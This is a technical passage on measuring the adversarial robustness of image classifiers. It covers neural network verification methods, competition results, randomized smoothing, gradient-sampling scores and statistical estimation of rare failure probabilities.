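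## Proven and estimated distances to the nearest error

If an attack finds a change of 6/255 that causes an error, the nearest error is at most 6/255 away. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, can give a lower bound on the same distance. If it proves that no change of up to 4/255 alters the answer, the nearest error must lie between 4/255 and 6/255. Other methods estimate a safe distance without proving it, and their estimates can be too large or too small.

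### Interval bounds in a network with two neurons

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both have the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The network has two neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of the pixels and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$a_1=x_1+x_2-200,\qquad a_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad h_i=\max(0,a_i),\qquad m=2.5-h_1-h_2 .$$

The output $m$ is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class, so the classifier is right as long as $m$ is positive. For the original image, both sums are zero and $m$ is 2.5. If each pixel can change by any amount up to 1, including fractions, there are infinitely many possible images, so a verifier can't try them all.

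The simplest proof method computes an interval for each value in the network, layer by layer. Each pixel lies between 99 and 101, so the sum $a_1$ is at least 99 + 99 − 200 = −2 and at most 2, and $a_2$ has the same range. After the ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The lead is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Since this bound is negative, it does not rule out an error.

The image may still be safe, because the bound combines two situations that can't occur together. The first neuron reaches 2 only if both pixels are 101, while the second reaches 2 only if $x_1$ is 101 and $x_2$ is 99. Interval bounds take the worst value of each neuron separately, and the resulting slack accumulates from layer to layer in a deep network.

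### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. If a neuron's sum $a$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its ReLU output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

$$\max(0,a)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$ the line is $a/2+1$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}+2\;=\;x_1-98\;\le\;3 .$$

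The second pixel has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals. The lower bound on the lead has risen from −1.5 to −0.5, but this is still not a proof.

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases in which a neuron is either off (its sum is negative or zero) or on. Within each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so that neuron no longer needs an approximate line.

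1. If the first neuron is off, $h_1=0$ and $h_2$ is at most 2. The lead is at least 0.5, and this case is finished.
2. If the first neuron is on, $h_1=a_1$. With the line for the second neuron, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits this case again.
3. If the first is on and the second is off, the lead is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
4. If both are on, $h_1+h_2=2x_1-200$, which is at most 2, and the lead is again at least 0.5.

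Every case now has a positive bound, so no change of up to 1 can cause an error. Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the distance each method can prove.

| Method | Lowest lead at a budget of 1 | Proves safety below a budget of |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The nearest error is at distance 1.25, where $x_1$ is 101.25 and the lead is zero. Interval and linear bounds are also correct, but they understate the safe distance by half and by a third, respectively.

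An exact answer can require checking up to $2^N$ cases, where $N$ is the number of neurons that could be on or off within the budget. Verifiers avoid most cases by tightening the bounds first. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to adjust the slopes of its lines and includes each case's on-or-off conditions when computing the bounds. It runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

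### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Verification researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each test case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, for example one image, one budget and 100 seconds. There are three main outcomes:

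- Verified: the tool has proved that the property holds for every allowed input.
- Falsified: the tool has found an allowed input that breaks the property, such as an adversarial example.
- Timed out: the tool has done neither within the limit, so the image may be safe or unsafe.

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases solved, or 93.8%. It verified 1,982 and falsified 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple baseline, which runs PGD and then linear bounds without any branching, solved 1,551.

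The overall share is of little use for judging image classifiers, because almost a third of the cases concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and others concern aircraft collision warnings or database systems. The table gives the winner's results on five image benchmarks.

| Images and networks | Parameters | Cases | Verified | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
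| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard its cases are to solve. The winner solved every case for the largest network, VGG-16, but some of those cases allow a change to only one of its 150,528 input values. For the transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller, 77 cases remained open, even though the allowed change was only 1/255. Transformers multiply internal values together, and the products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The way a network is written down also affects the difficulty. One benchmark contains networks whose designers rewrote them so that more neurons could be either on or off, without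 changing any output. The simple baseline solved only 43.3% of that benchmark's cases.

Several benchmarks contain deliberately chosen hard cases, so these shares are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that a basic linear-bound method can verify. The transformer set also excludes images on which PGD found an adversarial example after 1,000 restarts, which is why no tool falsified any of its cases.

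### How far to trust a proof

In the competition, a tool that falsifies a property must supply an input that violates it, which the organisers run through the network. The competition does not require a checkable proof when a tool claims that a property holds. A wrong claim of safety loses a tool 150 points, compared with the 10 it earns for a correct answer, but the error is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample.

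On the transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. The competition had no good way to check ACT's result because the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but they deserve less confidence than the winner's 123.

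One benchmark tests directly for false proofs, using networks built with hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of 60 cases, and the PGD-based baseline found none. The gap may be smaller for ordinary networks, which aren't designed to defeat attacks. α,β-CROWN also received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark.

Rounding is another source of doubt. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the order of operations can change the last digits. This can change the answer when the lead is very close to zero. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even their fixed reference software can't settle such cases for every implementation, and they name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Certificates whose lower bound is well above zero are much less affected.

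### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Measuring certified accuracy requires running the verifier on every test image. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, did this for six networks that he had trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and those runs alone took almost 35 days of computing.

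The first four rows of the table show his four CIFAR-10 networks, all with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and the last two repeat RobustBench figures from the previous section. In the first four rows, the highest possible robust accuracy is the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts, since every image that timed out might be safe. In the last two, it is the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Budget | Unaltered images | Certified | Highest possible robust accuracy |
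|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wider version | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| Seven-layer network | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wider version | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| Small network on RobustBench | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| WideResNet-94-16, RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.68% | none | 73.71% |

At 2/255 the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the other network. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%, so it may be the more robust one. Ranking the networks by certified accuracy therefore partly reflects how easy they are to verify.

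At 8/255 the verifier left few images undecided, so the true robust accuracy of the seven-layer network is within 1.34 percentage points of the certified value. That value is low because the network fails on most images, and a better verifier could barely raise it. The RobustBench leader withstands AutoAttack on about twice as many images. Nobody has a comparable proof for it, but its AutoAttack accuracy would have to be more than 36 points too high for the two networks to be equally robust. The independent attacks of Scionis and colleagues gave no sign of errors that large in AutoAttack's $\ell_\infty$ results.

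The choice is thus between a proven worst-case accuracy of 35% and a probable one of 70% or more. The certified seven-layer network also misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images. The leader is the better classifier for most uses, and the certified network is preferable only where an unproven claim has no value.

The choice is less stark at smaller budgets. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 66.04%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the two networks reached certified accuracies of 27.81% and 28.35% at 1/255, and their accuracies on unaltered images were about 41% and 42%.

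Kaulen drew 60 cases from all six networks for the competition. In his own runs, 36 of these cases had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60 (63.3%) within the time limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound must track every neuron, so it becomes impractical for large networks and wide budgets. Randomized smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier around the original. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the class that gets the most votes. The proof applies to this vote, so the original network can be of any size or design.

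Let $p$ be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. An adversary who moves the image by a distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The most damaging arrangement puts all the losing copies on the far side of a flat boundary, directly in the path of the move. For the losing copies to have a total probability of $1-p$ before the move, that boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the move, the share of losing copies is

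$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right),$$

which stays below one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other arrangement of the losing copies is less damaging, so the vote can't change within that distance.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, but a sample gives a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$, and the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

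Suppose the classifier assigns the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies of an image. If the true probability of that class were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{100{,}000}$. Setting that equal to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence, gives a lower bound of $\underline{p}=0.99993$ and a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.95 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

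With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about $3.8\sigma$, which requires every copy to receive the same class. A million copies, all given the same class, would raise it to about $4.35\sigma$, an increase of about a seventh for ten times the work. A little disagreement has a larger effect. If 1% of the 100,000 copies receive another class, the radius drops to about $2.3\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ increases all these radii in proportion, but it also makes the copies noisier, so the original classifier makes more mistakes on them.

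On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.95 covers every change of up to about 4.4/255 per value, so it would not certify the image at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one. The original may misclassify a copy that differs only slightly from the image, but the certificate remains valid because that copy counts for only one vote. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original for speed has no guarantee. Keeping the guarantee requires taking the vote in deployment, which means running the network many times per image. A vote among only a few copies can also produce the wrong result by chance.

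The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so up to ten invalid certificates among 10,000 certified test images would not be surprising. This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof, but for most purposes the choice of budget matters more than an error rate of one in a thousand.

### CLEVER: a safe distance from sampled gradients

Before verifiers could handle networks of useful size, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the safe distance for any classifier. It starts from a true mathematical bound. If the correct class leads class $j$ by $g_j(x)$, and this lead can fall by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance anywhere within a radius $r_0$ of the image, then no change smaller than

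$$\min\Big(\min_{j}\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\;r_0\Big)$$

can alter the answer. A lead of 3 that falls by at most 6 per unit is safe up to a distance of 0.5. In the two-pixel network the lead is 2.5 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, which gives 1.25, the exact distance to the nearest error.

For a real network, finding $L_j$ means finding the steepest gradient anywhere in the region, which is as hard as the original problem. Weng and colleagues estimated it from random samples:

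1. Draw 1,024 random points around the image and compute the size of the gradient of $g_j$ at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample can approach, and the only one of them with a finite upper end.
5. Use that upper end as the estimate of $L_j$.

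The last step extrapolates beyond the steepest gradient in the sample. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found that the data were compatible with the distribution for nearly all images. That supports the choice of distribution, but the test covers only the sampled gradients. A small region with a much steeper gradient could lie between the sampled points.

An attack can show that an estimate is too high. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.3 and the score is 0.4, the score is wrong for that image. The researchers compared scores with attack distances on three ImageNet networks, using 100 images and several target classes. The $\ell_2$ score exceeded the distance of a successful attack on at most 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on 15% to 25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They describe the differences for Inception-v3 as fairly small. With the $\ell_\infty$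 norm, no score exceeded the attack distance, but the average scores were several times smaller than the attack distances, which leaves much more room for errors that the attacks would not reveal.

Their smaller networks had larger discrepancies. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, attacks that aimed for the second most likely class needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.262, but the average CLEVER score for the same target was 0.599, more than twice as large. Nobody had altered this network to hide its gradients, so CLEVER can overstate the safe distance of an ordinary network too.

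### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the CLEVER score fails completely. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network to round every pixel value to one of 255 steps per unit. This hardly changes the picture or the network's answers. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point, and the score rises to its maximum, the sampling radius.

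The theory behind CLEVER requires a function without jumps, so the staircase alone could be dismissed as outside its scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp, which makes the theory apply. Sampling will still miss the ramps if they are short enough. If they take up a trillionth of each step on a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that any of the 512,000 sampled points lands on a ramp for any of the image's 3,072 values is about 0.2%.

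He also argued that rounding in computer arithmetic can produce the same effect by accident. He noted that the score estimates a bound without proving one, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network works. They can ignore the staircase when computing gradients and use the slope of the network behind it, as Athalye and colleagues had done to break defences. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network and 100 images. One version of the network reduced each colour value from eight bits to three, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. Both operations block ordinary gradients.

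| Network | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Three-bit colours | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores did not rise, so the correction worked for these two defences. The scores also stayed below the average distance of a strong attack on the untransformed network, which was 0.206 for the easiest target. According to the reply, CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients.

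The reply answers Goodfellow's example but not his general objection. He had already granted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. He was concerned about users who don't know about it, and the reply gives them no warning sign. The correction also gives up the score's mathematical basis, because it measures the slope of a different function from the one in use. CLEVER can help identify a weak attack when the attack's distance is far above the score, but the score should not serve as a guaranteed safe distance.

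### GREAT Score: an average over generated images

CLEVER needs the network's gradients and half a million samples for a single image and target class. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a much cheaper score for a whole classifier. A generative model produces an image of a requested class, and the classifier returns its confidence in every class. If $f_c$ is the confidence in the requested class and $f_k$ the confidence in class $k$, the image's score is

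$$g=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big(f_c-\max_{k\neq c}f_k,\;0\Big).$$

An image classified with 80% confidence in the right class and 15% in the next gets a score of about 0.81. A misclassified image gets zero, and the maximum score is 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores over many generated images, and Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest error.

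Part of their motivation is that a test set may not represent all the images a classifier could be given. When they ranked ImageNet classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack on random sets of 10,000 images, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.907 with the ranking on all 50,000. A generator can supply as many images as needed, and their theorem on sample size requires about 32,000 to bring the average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence.

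The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The confidences must lie between 0 and 1, which a standard output layer ensures. The generator must represent the real distribution of images, because the score measures robustness only on generated images. It must also produce the class the user requested, or correct answers will count as mistakes.

Even with all of these satisfied, the formula can't be a lower bound for every classifier. One counterexample uses single-pixel images whose grey value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The classifier labels values below 0.5 "dark" and the rest "light", always with full confidence. Every image scores 1.25, but no image is more than 0.5 from an error, and the true average distance is 0.25. The result is almost the same if the confidence changes steeply around 0.5 instead of jumping. A valid bound would need some limit on how quickly the confidence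 can change, as in the bound behind CLEVER.

The same problem arises with real networks. Multiplying all raw scores by 100, which stalled PGD in the previous section, also raises the GREAT Score without making the network more robust. In the CLEVER experiments, attacks on a conventional CIFAR-10 network needed an average $\ell_2$ change of only 0.195, but an image that such a network classifies with 99% confidence would get a GREAT Score of at least 1.22.

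The score may still be useful for ranking. Li and colleagues applied it to 17 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and reported that its ranking agreed closely with AutoAttack's, with up to 2,000 times less computation on CIFAR-10. They also describe a calibration step that uses known adversarial examples to choose the form and scale of the output layer. This corrects some of the differences in confidence scale between classifiers, but it makes the score depend on attacks again. Nearly all high entries on RobustBench come from adversarial training, so agreement within that group doesn't show that the score would detect a confident but fragile network.

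Li and colleagues also used the score to audit several online face recognition services. An outside auditor usually has no access to the weights or gradients that verifiers and CLEVER require. GREAT Score needs only the confidences that the service returns, and the auditor can send generated faces instead of photographs of real people. Scores are hard to compare between services, however, because each operator chooses its own confidence scale. An operator could raise its score by reporting more extreme confidences, without making the service harder to fool.

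## Random sampling and the estimation of rare failures

The distance to the nearest error doesn't measure how common errors are. Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the failure probability $p$ directly by drawing random perturbations from the input model, running the classifier on each one and counting the errors. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works for a network of any design, but finding rare failures takes an enormous number of draws.

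### The error of a plain sample

If $k$ of $n$ independent draws cause an error, the estimate of $p$ is $k/n$. A single draw counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ draws has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

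In $n$ random draws with failure probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$. Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 10,000 draws if $p$ is 1% and 3.3 billion if $p$ is 3 in 100 million. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, measure the error relative to $p$ because even a poor estimate of a tiny probability can have a small absolute error. If $p$ is 3 in 100 million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00000003, even though it misses the failures entirely.

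### The rule of three

A sample often contains no failures at all. With a failure probability of $p$, this happens in $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if $n$ independent random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability $p$ is about $3/n$. Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that $p$ is below 3 in 10,000, and lowering the limit to 3 in 100 million takes 100 million such trials. At 99.9% confidence, the level used for randomized smoothing, the limit is about $6.9/n$.

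Samples with no failures can be pooled across images, but the pooled bound applies only to the average failure probability of those images. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 images with 10,000 draws each and sees no failure. The ten million draws bound the average failure probability at 3 in 10 million. A single image could still have a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, because one such image among 999 that never fail gives the same average.

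If the sample contains failures, the engineer needs a confidence interval. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares several ways to construct one. The textbook interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the estimate. Wilson's interval instead computes the standard error from each candidate value of $p$. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. The table shows the 95% intervals, in failures per million, that the paper's formulas give for a sample of one million draws.

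| Failures in the sample | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 82.2 to 121.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

(The exact limit for zero failures is 3.7 and not 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.)

When the sample has no failures, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point zero, which implies that the classifier is certain never to fail. Wilson's interval looks reasonable in every row, but it can also miss the true rate too often. If the true rate is 0.1 per million, about 9.5% of samples contain at least one failure, and in those samples the interval starts at 0.18 per million or higher and so misses the true rate. A 95% interval should miss in at most 5% of samples. The exact interval is the right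 default for rare failures because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, though it is a little wider than necessary.

An engineer can also keep drawing samples until a set number of failures has appeared. With 30 failures, the relative uncertainty is roughly 36% either way, whatever the value of $p$. However, the number of draws needed is unknown in advance. It would average a billion if $p$ were 3 in 100 million, and sampling would never end if the classifier never failed.

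### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities by adapting a technique that dates back to a 1951 study of particle transmission. It divides one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The chain uses the property function $s$, the lead of the strongest wrong class over the right one, which is negative while the classifier is correct. For a series of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$,

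$$\Pr[s\ge 0]=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\times\Pr[s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1]\times\dots\times\Pr[s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}].$$

Each factor is the chance of reaching the next level from the one below it. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes along:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the input model, for example 10,000, and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level at the value that the top tenth of the points reach. If that value is above zero, use zero.
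3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of points at or above the level. Discard all the other points.
4. If the running estimate has dropped below a threshold $P_{\min}$, stop and return zero.
5. Draw randomly from the survivors, with replacement, until there are $N$ points again. Most of them are now duplicates.
6. Move every point $M$ times, for example 1,000 times, by the Metropolis-Hastings method described below.
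7. Return to step 2 with the moved points, unless the level has reached zero.

A Metropolis-Hastings move proposes a small random step and then accepts or rejects it. If every perturbation within the budget is equally likely, the algorithm accepts the step only if the new point is within the budget and its score is at or above the current level. For other input models, it accepts a step to a less likely point only some of the time, in proportion to that point's likelihood relative to the current one's. The moves spread the duplicates over the whole region above the level. Without them, the population would soon consist of copies of a few original draws and could never reach a higher score. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size continually so that about 23% of the proposals were accepted.

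Suppose the true failure probability is 3 in 100 million. The first seven levels each keep a tenth of the points, and at the last level, zero, three tenths of the points are failures. The product is

$$0.1^7\times 0.3=3\times10^{-8}.$$

With 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per point, one round of moves takes ten million runs of the network. The seven rounds before the final count take 70 million. If the points at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be the sum of the errors from the eight factors,

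$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\frac{1-P_k}{P_k}=\frac{7\times 9+2.3}{10{,}000},$$

which gives a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 5 billion draws for the same precision, some 70 times as many. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures, since a probability ten times smaller adds one round to the splitting but multiplies the plain sample by ten.

Webb and colleagues added the threshold in step 4 for neural networks. A classifier may have no errors within the budget, and without the threshold the levels would then approach zero indefinitely. Stopping at $P_{\min}$ is safe in the sense that the running estimate can only fall, so the final estimate would have been even smaller if the algorithm had continued.

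### What Webb and colleagues found

Their first test used a network small enough for formal verification. It takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide, so it isn't an image classifier. It comes with 500 properties, each a claim about the network's output on some region of inputs. Of these claims, 172 fail for some inputs in their region, and the other 328 hold for all of them.

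Splitting found violations of all 172 properties and returned zero for all 328 others. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws also returned zero for the 328, but it missed violations of 8 of the 172. Finding no violations in that many draws only bounds the probability of a violation at 3 in 10 billion, so plain sampling couldn't distinguish those 8 from properties that always hold. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. For the more common violations, where the plain estimates were reliable, the two methods agreed closely, and the results of 30 splitting runs barely differed.

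Increasing the number of points from 1,000 to 100,000 made no noticeable difference. Keeping a quarter or half of the points at each level, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for rarer violations. In those cases, making more moves per point improved the estimates.

Webb and colleagues next estimated failure probabilities around images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They used small networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten test images from each set. A plain estimate from 5 billion draws took about twenty minutes, while a splitting estimate took a few minutes. For MNIST, 250 moves per point gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more moves to reach the same accuracy.

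The CIFAR-100 network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters. Memory limited the population to 300 points. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, plain sampling took about an hour for 5 million draws, and the estimates again agreed. This check covers only fairly common failures, because 5 million draws yield 100 failures only if $p$ is at least 1 in 50,000. For rarer failures, the evidence that the splitting estimates are accurate is that they continue smoothly from the range where they could be compared with plain sampling.

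Another experiment tracked an MNIST network during training that made it easier to prove robust at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Failures also became rarer at a budget of 0.2. At 0.3, the failure probability fell at first but began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The verification method used in the training ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, but splitting did not.

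Webb and colleagues note that their method can miss counterexamples in a region whose probability is below $P_{\min}$ or exactly zero. For instance, a classifier might err only when two pixels have exactly the same value. Random draws from a continuous distribution will never produce such an input, but an adversary can. They therefore recommend the method for inputs that arise by chance. Against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest error may matter more.

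### A test that needs only two points

Many users don't need the failure probability itself, only an assurance that it is below a limit $p_c$. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, designed a statistical test for this purpose. Their method, the "last particle" simulation, is a form of splitting that discards one point at a time:

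1. Draw $N$ points from the input model. $N$ can be as small as two.
2. Find the point with the lowest score. Its score becomes the new level.
3. Replace it with a copy of a surviving point, and move the copy about 50 times without letting its score drop below the level.
4. If the lowest score is above zero, every point is a failure, so stop and reject the classifier for this image.
5. If $m$ steps have passed without this happening, accept it.

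The number of steps allowed, $m$, comes from a known result. If the replacement points are perfectly random draws from the region above the level, the number of steps a run takes to reach the failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. With two points and a failure probability of 1 in 10 billion, the mean is 46. Such a classifier would last through 64 steps only 1% of the time, so if a run lasts that long, we can reject the hypothesis that $p$ is above the limit at the 1% significance level. The reasoning is the same as in the rule of three, with steps in place of draws.

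The computation required grows with the logarithm of $1/p_c$. Lowering the limit from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-30}$ raises the number of steps from 64 to 167, whereas plain random sampling would need $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

Tit and colleagues estimated that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer network runs than that of Webb and colleagues. They compared one step of their method (50 runs) with one round of splitting (1,000 points with 1,000 moves each), but a round reduces the probability further than a step does, so it is fairer to compare total runs. For a limit of $10^{-10}$, their test needs about 3,200 runs. Ten rounds of splitting need ten million, or 100 million with the 10,000 points used for the collision network, which is about 3,000 or 30,000 times as many.

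Using only two points takes less computation and is enough for a test, but it gives a very poor estimate of $p$. Each step halves the estimate, so a typical run of 46 steps returns $2^{-46}$, about $1.4\times10^{-14}$, when the true value is $10^{-10}$. The average over a huge number of runs would be correct, because a few runs end early and return much larger values.

Tit and colleagues compared their test with ERAN, a formal verifier, in 225 cases on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with the probability limit set at $10^{-50}$. The test accepted all 107 cases that ERAN had certified. Of the 112 that ERAN had found unsafe, it rejected 103 and wrongly accepted 9. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a limit that was still not low enough. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because the networks have only five inputs, and a box-shaped failure region with a probability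 of $10^{-50}$ would span only one ten-billionth of the allowed range of each input. It seems at least as likely that the moving points never reached the failures. Ten repetitions gave identical decisions, so agreement between runs did not show that a decision was correct.

They also ran the test on images, using uniform random perturbations. For four MNIST networks and a limit of $10^{-35}$, the table compares the share of images the test accepted with the share a fast verifier could prove safe.

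| Budget | Proved safe | Accepted by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The share of images with no adversarial example should lie between the two columns. At larger budgets this range is too wide to be very useful. The verifier may be too weak to prove that a safe image is safe, and the test, by design, does not count errors rarer than its limit.

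On 100 ImageNet images that each network had classified correctly, with a limit of $10^{-15}$ and a budget of 0.02, the test accepted 81% with ResNet-50 and 71% with the smaller MobileNet. It needed about 1,400 to 1,500 runs of the network per image, whereas plain sampling would need, by the rule of three, $3\times10^{15}$ draws without a failure for each accepted image. The test's significance level is exact only if the moves produce perfectly random replacements. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially as the number of moves grows, but not that the 20 moves used here are enough.

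### Moves that follow the gradient

Random steps in thousands of dimensions rarely lead towards an error. Attacks solve this problem by using the gradient, and Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, did the same for sampling. Gradient-based moves need a smooth target, so they replaced the hard levels with gradually changing weights. Let $V=\max(0,-s)$ be the amount by which a perturbation falls short of causing an error. Then

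$$Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[e^{-\beta V(\delta)}\big]$$

equals 1 at $\beta=0$. As $\beta$ grows, perturbations far from an error lose their weight, and in the limit only the failures count, so $Z_\beta$ becomes the failure probability. The algorithm raises $\beta$ in stages and multiplies the ratios between them, just as splitting multiplies the shares of survivors.

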